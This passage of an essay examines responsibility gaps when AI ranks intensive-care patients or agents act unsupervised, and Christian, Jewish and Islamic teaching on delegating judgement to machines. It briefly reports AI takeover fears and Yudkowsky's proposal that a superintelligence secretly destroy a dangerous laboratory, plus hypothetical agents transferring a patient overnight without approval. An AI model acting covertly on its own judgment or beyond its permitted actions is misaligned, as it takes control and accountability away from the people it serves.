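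The physician is in a similar position if hospital policy makes her responsible for the final decision. If a patient dies, she will have to explain why she accepted or rejected the computer's ranking. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she had the time, information and training to decide better.

Someone more senior might offer to answer in her place. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do, as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. It proposes that they can make themselves answerable this way, even after the harm has happened, without becoming liable to punishment. The medical director could do this for the widow, but it would mean little unless the director could also find out why the software ranked the man fourth.

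### When no one approves each step

With an AI agent, there may be nobody in the physician's position. An agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Suppose the hospital tells one to keep enough intensive-care beds free. During the night it exchanges messages with another hospital's agent, books an ambulance and transfers a patient who turns out to be too ill to move. The physician finds out in the morning. The two agents come from different companies, and each did something that would have been harmless if the other had behaved differently.

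*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Roughly, an epistemic gap means that it is hard to find out who is responsible, and a control misalignment means that the wrong people have control or nobody does. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. The hospitals could reduce the epistemic gap by recording every message and who gave each agent its instructions. Even a perfect record would not correct a control misalignment, but the hospitals might address that by forbidding their agents to move a patient without a doctor's consent.

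The A-corps proposed in *How to Count AIs* (2026) would give the patient's family a legal entity to sue. This might solve the problem of compensation, which Danaher already considered the easier one. It would do less for people who want someone punished. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for the banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

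### Answering for a choice and making it

A choice can be a person's own even if she never has to answer to anyone for it, as when she votes in a secret ballot. But the voter could still say why she voted as she did, if only to herself. If she had no reasons and had marked the paper wherever a machine pointed, it would be much harder to say that she had chosen the candidate.

If the physician has good grounds to trust the software, she can answer for relying on its ranking, as she could for taking any advice. But she can't answer for putting this man fourth, because none of her reasons explains his place in the ranking. Her autonomy doesn't extend to the choice between the patients, because she didn't make it.

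Having to answer for decisions may also help people keep the ability to choose. The legal philosopher John Gardner called the ability to explain oneself "basic responsibility" and thought it central to being a reflective person in society. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who expect questions become more aware of how their actions affect others. If nobody asks a physician for reasons, she might gradually stop looking for them. Some people may welcome the chance not to answer, since experimenters have found that people cheat more when they can leave the cheating to a machine. Some religious writers hold that people must never hand over moral judgement.

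Danaher has argued that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he considers choices in which every option means a serious moral loss. If a physician gives the last bed to one patient, another may die, and there may be no right answer. Making such choices week after week is a heavy burden. If she passes them to a colleague, the colleague bears that burden, but a machine can make them without suffering. Danaher thinks this is an advantage, but people can have it only if they accept that sometimes nobody will answer for the result.

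This is a good reason to relieve the physician, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh urgency against the years of life a patient could expect. That decision is also tragic, and the people who make it can explain their reasons. If the hospital wants to spare the physician the choice, its ethics committee can set the weights publicly and answer for them to the families. The hospital can also stop asking her to sign for a decision she didn't make.

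## Christian accounts: dominion, the image of God and the power of a few

Nearly everyone agrees that some human being should answer for how a hospital rations beds. Christians have a particular reason to think so. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his image, tells them to fill the earth and subdue it, and gives them dominion over the fish, the birds and the animals on land. If God has entrusted people with this task and will ask how they carried it out, they can't hand it to a machine just because the machine does it better.

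### A grant with limits

In that chapter, the Hebrew verb for having dominion also describes the rule of kings, and the one for subduing can mean conquest. But in the next chapter, God puts the first man in a garden to till it and keep it. The historian Lynn White argued in 1967 that Western Christians had relied on the first passage to justify exploiting nature. Pope Francis answered this charge in *Laudato Si'* (2015), an encyclical, which is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. He denied that dominion means absolute power over other creatures and told Christians to read the first passage together with the duty to till and keep. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, likewise describes science and technology as ways of caring for creation and developing it.

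Genesis doesn't list other people among the things God gave humans to rule. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine concluded from this that God meant rational creatures to rule only irrational ones, so people were to rule animals and not one another. He wrote that slavery came into the world through sin, but he still told slaves to obey. A generation earlier, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, had gone further and asked slave-owners what price they thought they could put on the image of God.

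On this reading, mastery over things never included mastery over people. A machine that ruled people would reverse the order in Genesis, because something people had made would govern them. A company that ruled people through machines would break Augustine's limit as earlier rulers did, but with more capable tools.

### What the image might be

Genesis never explains what the image of God is. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts theologians' answers into three kinds: a capacity (usually reason), a task of ruling the world for God, and a relationship with God and other people.

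Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, located the image of God in the human intellect. According to Dorobantu, few theologians now hold such a view, because biologists have found in other animals, wholly or in part, most of the mental abilities once thought uniquely human. A machine that reasoned better than people would also challenge the view, but Aquinas already believed that angels are far more intelligent than people and, in their intellectual nature, more like God. He didn't conclude that angels should therefore govern human societies. Someone who locates the image in reason can likewise accept that a more intelligent creature could exist, but will need some other argument for leaving people in charge.

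Theologians who see the image of God as a task base this view on the ancient Near East, where a king was called the image of a god because he exercised authority on the god's behalf. Dorobantu asks whether robots that ruled the world better than people would be better images of God. He points out that people have not ruled it very well, given factory farming and the warming of the atmosphere.

One answer is that God gave people the task without requiring them to be the best at it. The New Testament letter to the Hebrews makes this point about angels, saying that God has not subjected the world to come to them. Likewise, a judge keeps her office even when a better lawyer appears before her. But a steward owes the owner good work, and would be a poor steward if he refused a better method to protect his own position. In Jesus's parable of the talents, the master tells the servant who buried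 his money that he should at least have left it with the bankers. So handing work over isn't unfaithful in itself, though the servant, not the bankers, still had to account for the money.

Dorobantu takes a different answer from the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who held that people have a priestly calling to raise the world up to God through their free work, until they can meet him in it. A machine might irrigate a valley better than any farmer, but it couldn't offer the harvest to God in the farmer's place. This answer protects a role that matters a great deal to believers, but it also concedes a lot. Dorobantu accepts that AI may outmatch people on what he calls the historical side of their dominion, so people could keep their priestly role and still lose control of every decision about water, wages and war.

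Dorobantu is more confident about the relational reading, whose best-known modern defender was the Swiss Protestant Karl Barth. He argues that people love one another partly because they are mortal and incomplete, and that God made himself vulnerable on the cross. A machine that had backup copies and decided everything purely by calculation would, on his account, have no reason to take such risks. That is a doubtful description of systems that learn from human writing, including love letters. Dorobantu himself calls it unwise to declare that machines will never become selves. The relational reading could still hold if they did, because a machine that came to love God would not end anyone else's relationship with him.

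The Vatican warns that people who turn to technology in place of God and other people risk exchanging real relationships for a "lifeless image". It also holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skill or achievement, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much worth as a mathematician. A machine can't take this worth away by outperforming people, but it can still take their work and their say in public life.

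### From Lake Como to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial labour. Leo XIII complained that a few very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". Leo XIV said soon after his election that he chose his name partly because he saw AI as another industrial revolution.

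Leo begins the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, "Technology and dominance", with what Francis called the technocratic paradigm. The Vatican had described this as the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems, which leads people to set dignity and fraternity aside in the name of efficiency.

Francis took much of the idea from Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest on whom he had once started a doctoral thesis. In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, Guardini compared a sailing boat with an ocean liner. The sailor masters the wind and waves but has to feel and respect them, while the liner's passengers eat and sleep as though there were no sea. By 1950, in *The End of the Modern World*, Guardini worried that people had acquired immense power without learning how to use it. He thought power always needs a person who answers for it in conscience, and that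 without one, something worse than accident takes over.

Ellul described much the same world a few years later, but Guardini put more hope in character. Guardini didn't want people to go back to sailing boats, and argued that they could shape the new age only if they first accepted it. This is one reason popes who borrow his diagnosis don't tell Catholics to give up their machines. But because his remedy relies on character, it is open to Marx's objection that competition constrains even a conscientious mill owner.

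Leo also warns that people who rely on AI may weaken their own judgement. Bainbridge had found this in plant operators, whose skills were needed in case the plant failed. In Catholic moral teaching, judgement matters even when nothing goes wrong, because prudence, the ability to see what is right in a particular case, is a virtue that people acquire by practice. A man who asks a program whether to forgive a debt or visit a difficult relative may get good advice every time and still become less able to be a good man without it. The Vatican quotes Francis, who contrasted a machine's technical choice among possibilities with the decisions people make in their hearts.

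The Vatican allows AI to assist with decisions and warns only against becoming overly dependent on it. A nephew who asks an AI what illness his aunt has, and then decides for himself whether to go, still exercises prudence. Assistance is harder to distinguish from overdependence for the physician in the intensive-care unit, because she receives a single ranking that combines medical facts with moral weights.

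Leo also insists on accountability for the decisions that people delegate. According to the Vatican's note, anyone who uses AI for a task and follows its results is ultimately responsible for the power he has delegated. The Vatican also wants somebody accountable at each stage. But where there is a responsibility gap, the people held responsible may be unable to answer for the decision. The transparent algorithms that the note also demands would help them. Without that transparency, a rule that the human always answers could turn the physician into Elish's crumple zone.

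This teaching has addressed work since 1891. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II read the command to subdue the earth as a command to work. He called technology a person's ally, but said it can become almost an enemy when it replaces workers or takes away their satisfaction and responsibility. Danaher could reply that most jobs offered little of either. John Paul would have agreed about many jobs, and would have wanted them changed. He thought people become more fully human by working, so in his view an income from the machines' owners would make up for lost wages but not for the loss of work itself.

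### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI system follows the intentions of the people in charge of it, and Leo objects that those people are few. Perfect alignment could make this problem worse. If one company's assistant advises half a country on how to vote, raise children and treat the sick, it will spread the company's view of a good life. The more reliably the assistant follows the company, the less anyone else's view will count. Dorobantu notes that cultures share no single set of values, and argues that religious traditions should be part of the discussion about which values to build in.

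C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Anglican writer, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument." His examples were the aeroplane and the radio, which some people can withhold from others or use against them, and the contraceptive, with which one generation decides who will belong to the next.

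The same holds for every generation, Lewis continued, because each one shapes its successors. If one generation finally learned to make people think and want whatever it liked, it would have more power than any other. Its descendants would have less power than their ancestors, however marvellous their machines, because somebody else would already have decided how they would use them. Within the powerful generation, too, the shaping would be done by a small group, whom Lewis called the Conditioners.

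He then argued that they could not be guided by morality if they saw it as one more thing to manufacture in other people. With no standard left, they would act on their strongest impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would therefore be ruling humanity through the whims of a few people, just when humanity seemed to have conquered it completely.

Lewis's first claim is too sweeping. Doctors eradicated smallpox by the end of the 1970s, and this gave hardly anyone power over others, except perhaps the two laboratories that still keep the virus. The claim fits AI much better, because people go on needing the service and the company can change or withdraw it. But most of today's users are adults who also have parents, books and rival products. A child whose only tutor from the age of four was one company's program would be much closer to what Lewis feared.

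Lewis's second claim depends on the Conditioners having given up morality, and although the people who train AI systems mostly haven't, this would not have reassured him. In his essay *Equality*, from the same year, he did not dispute Aristotle's view that some people are fit only to be slaves, but rejected slavery because "I see no men fit to be masters". Lewis's objection, unlike Pettit's, is that no fallen human being is certain to use a master's power well, so a Christian who follows him has a reason to restrain AI companies without thinking their managers unusually wicked.

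The Catholic principle of subsidiarity offers a way to divide such power. Pius XI wrote in 1931 that it is wrong for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself, and the Vatican applies this principle to the management of AI. For example, a school could decide how a tutoring program should handle a question about God or sex. But the school would have little choice if the same company had shaped how every program on sale responds.

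Leo calls for "disarming" AI. In his first speech as pope, in May 2025, he spoke of a peace that is unarmed and disarming, and a few days later he asked journalists to disarm their words, so he probably has more than weapons in mind. A company's influence over what people believe can't be counted and melted down like guns, so this kind of disarmament would need somebody able to check that it had taken place.

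### Does it matter whether machines understand?

Leo denies that machines understand. The Vatican had earlier written that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a history and relationships. It argued that people learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset, while a device that works only with data does not.

A critic can accept all of this about present systems and still doubt that it will always be true. The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but engineers might one day change that. It also says that AI lacks a physical body, but engineers already give AI systems robot bodies. The note's defenders may answer that sensors and motors don't make a living body, which can fall ill and die. Dorobantu, writing before either document appeared, observed that nobody has a convincing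 scientific theory of why people have experiences, and that anyone who calls machines mere algorithms can be told that science describes people in much the same way. An immaterial soul would settle the matter for those who believe in one, but he thinks that most contemporary philosophers would have the same questions about the soul.

Some of the Church's conclusions depend on its denial that machines understand anything. A machine that understands nothing can't share the blame for a death, and a lonely man's friendship with a chatbot is one-sided for the same reason. If machines came to understand, the Church would have to argue for both conclusions again.

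The conclusions about power don't depend on whether machines understand or experience anything. The nephew who stops exercising his judgement loses it whether or not his adviser understands aunts. A company can have a hold over its customers regardless of what, if anything, its product experiences. Machines that did understand people might manipulate them more skilfully, which would strengthen the case for Leo's warnings.

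The denial can also falsely reassure readers that a machine that can't think can't take control. Pettit's undemanding account of agency suggests that it could. The Vatican doesn't make this mistake. It warns that people may become less able to keep control as AI systems learn more independently.

### Babel, idols and providence

In 2019, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signatories said that people may not use any technology to usurp the dominion that God entrusted to humanity alone, or cede their moral responsibility to any AI that will ever exist. They also rejected using AI as a reason to pursue lives of pure leisure, a position closer to John Paul II's than to Danaher's.

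Delegates to the Convention's 2023 meeting then adopted their own resolution. It called for "the utmost care and discernment" and declared that God alone has the power to create life, while welcoming the technology's opportunities, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. Such resolutions do not bind individual Baptists, as a former head of the denomination's ethics commission explains in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), but they indicate where the consensus lies. Delegates to the 2026 meeting affirmed the importance of attending church in person amid the growth of technology, according to the Baptist Messenger (2026), which is a more everyday form of the relational reading.

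Orthodox bishops who met in Crete in 2016 listed the manipulation of human freedom, and the use of people as mere means, among the dangers of scientific progress. They added that knowledge doesn't move the will, since people know the dangers and carry on. Several Orthodox churches, including the Russian, did not attend, so even these bishops did not speak for all Orthodox Christians.

In September 2026, British evangelicals discussed the possibility of an AI takeover after an Anthropic researcher estimated a more than ten per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership called talk of human extinction overblown, but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if people with evil intentions used them. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science,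 was cynical about companies that began urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. His suspicion may be justified, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

The biophysicist David Watts went further, calling the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that rests on a materialist view of the world. But a danger can be serious without being inevitable, and someone who believes in souls can still expect a soulless machine to outwit him. Watts also argued that people lived for millennia without electricity, which robots can't do. Most of today's more than eight billion people depend on electricity for food or clean water, though, so turning it off would be a desperate defence. Watts expected superintelligent robots to learn humanity's selfishness from the internet, split into rival factions and destroy one another. If he is right about the selfishness,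 Lewis's objection to human masters would apply to machine ones too, and people couldn't count on surviving a war between the machines.

Other people interviewed by Evangelicals Now were more concerned about the builders. The astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson and the Baptist minister Mike Jackson turned to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language decide to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. Wilkinson sees a search for fame, fortune and "security outside God" in technology since then. He thinks people go wrong by seeking that kind of security, and that the builders of Babel would have gone wrong even if the tower had been safe to live in.

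The prophets made a similar complaint about idols. In Isaiah, a man cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half the wood and carves the other half into a god that he begs to save him. The Vatican's note argues that AI may be more seductive than the old idols, because they had mouths but couldn't speak, whereas AI at least appears to. It adds that people who treat AI as a being greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, and become slaves of their own work. Readers who agree would see Luck's comparison of a superintelligence with God as an example of this temptation.

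The fear of idolatry could be justified even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because a machine doesn't need any power of its own to become an idol. Dorobantu takes both dangers seriously. He worries about handing power to a technology that people could quickly lose control of, and about the growing assumption that a superintelligence would be good as long as it didn't kill us. He writes that people might become its pets, and that they can't say what would be wrong with that without asking what human life is for.

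Some evangelicals think that God would never allow the worst to happen. The 2019 statement told Christians not to fear any technological development, because God is sovereign over history and nothing will ever supplant the image of God in people. A Christian can find support for this in God's promise to Noah never again to destroy all life by a flood, or in Paul's expectation that some believers will still be alive when Christ returns. These passages may give her grounds to doubt that machines will kill everybody, but not to conclude that people will stay free. The Bible describes God as sovereign throughout Israel's generations of slavery in Egypt and its later deportation to Babylon.

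Trust in God does not excuse carelessness. Jesus refused to put God to the test when the devil invited him to jump from the top of the temple because angels would catch him. The 2019 signatories asked for wisdom and care as well as confidence, and everyone Evangelicals Now interviewed agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer. They would probably disagree about what care requires. Seventy British MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to back a bill on superintelligence and to seek an international ban on developing it. Christians who mainly fear machine rule have good reason to support this request. It may also appeal to those who mainly fear idolatry, although a ban would not help someone who asks a chatbot every night whether God has forgiven him.

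## Jewish and Islamic accounts: the golem, the servant and the trust given to humans

Jews read the same creation story as Christians, but the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, adds a story in which a rabbi makes a man. The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) translates the passage, in which Rava, a Babylonian rabbi of the fourth century, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that another rabbi made him and says, "Return to your dust!" The passage then mentions two rabbis who studied a book about creation every Sabbath eve, produced a calf and ate it.

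Rava's man neither rebels nor works. Later readers paid most attention to his silence. According to a prayer-book commentary from 1560, included in Sefaria's online collection of texts on the subject, people can make a creature but only God can give it speech. Around 1700, Rabbi Tsvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a man could count toward the ten worshippers needed for communal prayer. He decided that the man could not, partly because Zeira would hardly have destroyed someone who could be counted.

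A chatbot would pass Zeira's test. Someone who thinks it is still only dust can say that real speech requires understanding, as the 1560 commentary suggests by mentioning speech together with intelligence. Unlike Zeira, she would then need a way to tell understanding from a good imitation of it.

### The golem that grew

People later called such a creature a golem. Medieval Jews looked for instructions for making one in the Book of Creation, which was supposed to contain God's plan for the world in ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet (Schäfer, *Golem Variations*). Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, believed that a mystic shaped the clay to contemplate God's creative power, not to make a servant, and let the figure dissolve as soon as it had served that purpose (*Brave New Golems*, Jewish Review of Books).

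Rubin (2013) points out in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* that golems that are hard to control appear only in the early modern period, and rarely even then. The best-known early examples concern a rabbi in the Polish town of Chełm. Jacob Grimm, the fairy-tale collector, published a version in 1808. In it, a clay servant does the housework and has the Hebrew word for truth on its forehead. It grows every day, so its owner must eventually rub out the first letter, which leaves the word for dead. One careless owner lets his golem grow until he can't reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and crushes him.

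The story of the golem of Prague, which protects Jews from their persecutors, came later. Its supposed maker, Rabbi Judah Loew, died in 1609, and the Jewish Museum Berlin says that nobody knows how he became the hero of these stories. The full version dates from 1909, when Yudl Rosenberg published a manuscript that he claimed was old but had forged himself.

The Talmud gives little support to the moral often drawn from the story, that humans shouldn't play God, since it describes two rabbis who create a calf every week and eat it. Grimm's golem obeys every order, including the last one. Its owner dies because he kept a useful servant until it had grown too tall for him to reach the letter that would stop it. He would have been safe if he had erased the letter a month earlier, but he still found the golem convenient then.

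Scholem compared the golem with a computer in a speech on 17 June 1965, which *Commentary* magazine printed in 1966. He had suggested that Israel's Weizmann Institute call its new computer Golem Aleph, and its builder, Chaim Pekeris, agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* gives his reasons. Both golems worked by combining symbols, but the new one used two digits instead of twenty-two letters, which Scholem called progress. It also ran on electricity rather than the power of God's name. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, whereas the computer seemed able to learn. He ended by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world."

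Scholem was joking for much of the speech, but he saw the computer's ability to learn as an advantage, while Matthias later blamed that ability for the responsibility gap. Scholem addressed his request to the machine and its maker. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who calls herself a Jewish humanist, instead wants careful regulation of AI research. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, she agrees with much of Pope Leo's encyclical but favours such regulation where he wants AI disarmed.

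In the version Scholem told, Rabbi Loew put the golem to rest before every Sabbath, and it went on a rampage the one Friday he forgot. Observant Jews also put away their phones and computers from Friday evening to Saturday night. They do this because God commanded rest, but it resembles the temporary disconnection that Winner proposed as a test of dependence. The test is incomplete, since Jewish law generally allows a machine to keep running if someone started it beforehand.

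### "Not in heaven"

In another Talmudic story, known as the oven of Akhnai and set around the end of the first century, the rabbis argue about whether an oven made of separate pieces with sand between them can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it can't, and the majority disagree. He calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it uproots itself. A stream flows backwards and the walls of the study house begin to fall, but his colleagues don't change their minds. Then a voice from heaven declares that Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua replies with a phrase from Deuteronomy, that the law "is not in heaven", and another rabbi explains that God has already given it to people and told them to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later reports that God laughed and said his children had defeated him.

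In a Vox essay, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (2025), Sigal Samuel used it to ask whether even a perfectly good superintelligence should make people's decisions. She put the question to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio sided with Rabbi Joshua. He said that human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so even a godlike intelligence could not tell people what they want.

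Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish community, remembered the story and still sided with Eliezer. Once somebody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, he would like it to work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew. If a large majority would firmly want something, the machine should do it. It might destroy a dangerous laboratory without telling anyone, so people would not have to choose whether to listen to a voice that knows better than they do.

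This proposal respects people's values but takes the reflection away from them, and people who govern their own lives have to do at least some of the thinking themselves. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that a woman would give up meat if she thought about it for ten years, so it closes the livestock farms. It has acted on reasons she would endorse, but she hasn't endorsed them yet and knows only that she can't buy meat.

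The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested to Samuel that AI should hand certain choices back to people. A woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother may have no best option, and Chang thinks people become who they are by committing to one option in such cases. When Samuel worried that a machine trained this way would stay silent on everything important, Chang answered that we should want it to.

A Jerusalem Post article also uses the story to argue against submitting to accurate machines. It contrasts AI with the oracle at Delphi, whose riddles people had to interpret. One of its examples is a machine that diagnoses cancer better than any radiologist. The story doesn't fit this example well, because a majority of rabbis can decide how the law treats an oven, but a vote can't change whether a patient has a tumour. In the intensive-care unit, a patient's chance of survival is likewise a matter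 of fact, but the weight given to his age is more like the purity of the oven, which people can reasonably insist on settling themselves.

The rabbis also believed God had given them the authority to decide, so not even God's own voice could take it back in the middle of an argument. The case for letting a company's software overrule them would be much weaker. Readers who don't believe God gave anyone the law need a different argument for leaving decisions to humans, such as Danaher's view that people should take part in decisions that bind them.

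The rest of the story is less flattering to the majority of rabbis, who burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and ban him from their company. When he grieves, the crops fail. The Talmud tells this story in a discussion of how people hurt one another with words. Samuel objects that Yudkowsky's machine could impose the majority's wishes on everyone else, but the rabbis in this story impose theirs on Eliezer without a machine.

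The Talmud sometimes accepts heavenly voices. After the schools of Hillel and Shammai have argued for three years, a voice announces that the law follows Hillel's school, and later commentators had to explain why the rabbis listened that time. Joshua once had to accept a human ruling he thought was mistaken. He and the head of the rabbinic court had calculated different dates for the Day of Atonement. The head ordered him to appear with his stick and his money on the day Joshua believed was holy, and Joshua obeyed. So the tradition gives authority to qualified scholars deciding together, and an individual may have to give way to them even when he is right.

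Rabbis still disagree about how much help those scholars may take from machines. In March 2026, the Orthodox Union, a large American Jewish organisation, released an app that uses AI to help people study religious texts. Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, criticised it and said AI should not resolve rabbinic debates, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). DZ Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute objects even to rabbis using AI to write sermons, because he thinks people want at least one place where they deal only with other people.

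Jewish law has also long considered who is to blame for what an instrument does. In a 2019 legal opinion, excerpted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), Rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote that whipping an autonomous vehicle would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. The courtyard example comes from the Talmud, which normally blames the person who commits a sin rather than the person who sent him, because the one who was sent should have obeyed God. One rabbi says this doesn't apply to a courtyard because God gave courtyards no commandments, and another because a courtyard can't refuse. On either view, someone who uses a machine to steal is the thief. The rule is less helpful when the owner never intended the harm, as with the man from the rural clinic.

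### The virtuous servant owner

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), Mois Navon, a scholar of Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University, asks how owning humanlike robots would affect the owner's character. He considers only robots without minds, which can't suffer. He takes seriously the fear that people who order such robots about will become harsher towards other people.

Navon's main evidence for this danger is Frederick Douglass's memoir of slavery in the United States. Douglass recalled a mistress who had never owned a slave before and at first treated him as one human being treats another, until slavery turned her heart to stone. Navon thinks she was corrupted by learning that she had to treat Douglass as a thing and break his will to keep him obedient. An obedient machine has no will to break, so its owner would not need to become fierce.

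Navon finds a better model in the code of Jewish law that Moses Maimonides wrote in the twelfth century. Maimonides says that the law allows a master to work a non-Jewish slave relentlessly, but that virtue and wisdom require him to feed the slave first, with the same food he eats himself, to listen to his complaints, and not to shout at him or humiliate him. Some of Maimonides' reasons concern the slave, who was formed in a womb just as his master was. Others concern the master, who should imitate God's mercy "over all His works". Navon wonders whether those works might include robots.

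Navon thinks that a robot's owner should say please and thank you to it and never hit it. He also thinks engineers should program it to object when its owner is abusive. He wants people to keep calling it a servant, because the word would stop them from mistaking it for a friend. Anyone who began to think of it as a person would have to admit to being a slaveholder, and Navon expects that thought to repel them.

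Douglass's mistress makes this doubtful. She knew Douglass was a person and still got used to owning him. A child who grows up with a polite robot might likewise think of it as somebody and see nothing wrong with owning it. The robot's objections may not help much either, since a customer who dislikes them can buy a model that doesn't complain.

Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's account of master and servant to automation, and Navon replies briefly. He grants that automation may make people dependent and alienate them from nature, but says that this would happen whatever they called their robots and is the drawback of being freed from their burdens. Although he answers the fear that mastery will make people cruel, he doesn't answer the fear that it will make them helpless, since someone who thanks his robot for every dinner may still forget how to cook. In his thesis, *The Moral Status of AI*,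 Navon also considers robots with minds, which people could not justify owning just by treating them politely.

### A trust that the mountains refused

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth, and they ask why he would choose someone who will spread corruption and shed blood. He answers by teaching Adam the names of all things, which the angels don't know. Modern Muslims often translate *khalifa* as steward or deputy, but the word can also mean successor, and many early commentators took it to mean that people succeeded earlier inhabitants of the earth or one another. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Taymiyya rejected the idea that God has a deputy, arguing that only someone who is absent needs one. The position has conditions on any of these readings. When God makes David a *khalifa*, he tells him to judge people truthfully and not to follow his own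 desires.

The Qur'an also says that God has made ships, rivers, cattle, the sun and the moon serve people, an idea called *taskhir*. It teaches people to say, when they mount an animal or board a ship, that God subjected it to them and that they could not have done so themselves. Many Muslims now say the same prayer in cars and aeroplanes. Someone who says it sincerely can't regard her mastery as something she owns, though the prayer doesn't forbid intelligent machines.

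In chapter 33, verse 72 of the Qur'an, God offers the trust, or *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which fear it and refuse. The human being takes it on, and the verse describes him as unjust and ignorant. Commentators have commonly understood the trust as the duties God imposes, with reward for keeping them and punishment for failing. Many modern readers take it to be moral freedom.

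In Islamic commercial law, a person entrusted with someone else's goods usually owes nothing if a thief takes them through no fault of hers, but she usually has to pay if she passed them to a stranger without permission. If God entrusted people with judging right and wrong, those who let a machine do it for them are in a similar position to the person who gave the goods away. They had no permission to hand over that judgement, even if the machine does it very well.

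This doesn't rule out all delegation. Islamic law lets people appoint agents to sell a house or conclude a marriage, but not to perform their daily prayers. Using a machine to compare house prices is much like appointing an agent. It is harder to say whether a man may use one to judge if he has treated his brother fairly, because working that out for himself may be part of what God asks of him.

The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane has built an ethics on trusteeship. He thinks modern people who see themselves as sovereign over nature end up surrendering to technology and the market while still believing they are in control. Ellul and Marx described similar surrenders. Taha explains this one by saying that people forgot they were trustees, so he looks for the remedy in religious practice. That would do little to restrain a company whose directors don't share the practice.

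### Answering to God

*Taklif* is the responsibility that God places on every sane adult whom his message has reached. The Qur'an says that no one will bear another's burden. A few verses before the passage about the trust, people who are being punished plead in vain that they only obeyed their leaders, who misled them. Someone who blamed a decision on a computer's ranking would presumably do no better, and the computer can't take the blame, since it has no *taklif*.

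The Qur'an also says that God does not burden anyone beyond their capacity. The physician who could not have known about the error in the ranking would therefore not answer for it as though she had known. Muslims who believe that God knows exactly what each person knew and intended have reason to think that no responsibility gap will last forever. But the widow has to deal with a hospital and a court, where people lack this knowledge.

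Muslims already rely on machines to calculate prayer times and find the direction of Mecca, but they disagree about whether calculation can determine when Ramadan begins. The Fiqh Council of North America decided in 2006 to accept astronomical calculation. Other authorities still want somebody to see the new crescent moon, because the Prophet Muhammad told people to fast when they saw it. Like Rabbi Joshua, these authorities can accept that a calculation is correct but deny that it settles a religious duty.

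Machines have also begun to give religious rulings. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, a chat program that answers questions about prayer. A *fatwa* is a qualified scholar's advice on a question of Islamic law, so the person who asks for one remains responsible for what she does. In a well-known saying, the Prophet told a man to consult his heart, whatever rulings people gave him.

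A program can probably give reliable answers about the number of daily prayers, but other questions are harder because the right answer can depend on who is asking. In an early report, a man asked the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas whether a murderer could repent, and he said no. His companions were surprised, because he had always said yes. He explained that the man looked angry and seemed to be planning a murder. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi warned muftis to ask about a questioner's local customs before giving him a ruling from a book. A program might also collect information about customs, and with a camera it might even detect anger. But it would not be accountable to God for the ruling, as Muslims believe a mufti is. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, held a conference in August 2025 on forming sound muftis in the age of AI, which suggests that it expects muftis to remain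 human.

### Which benefits count

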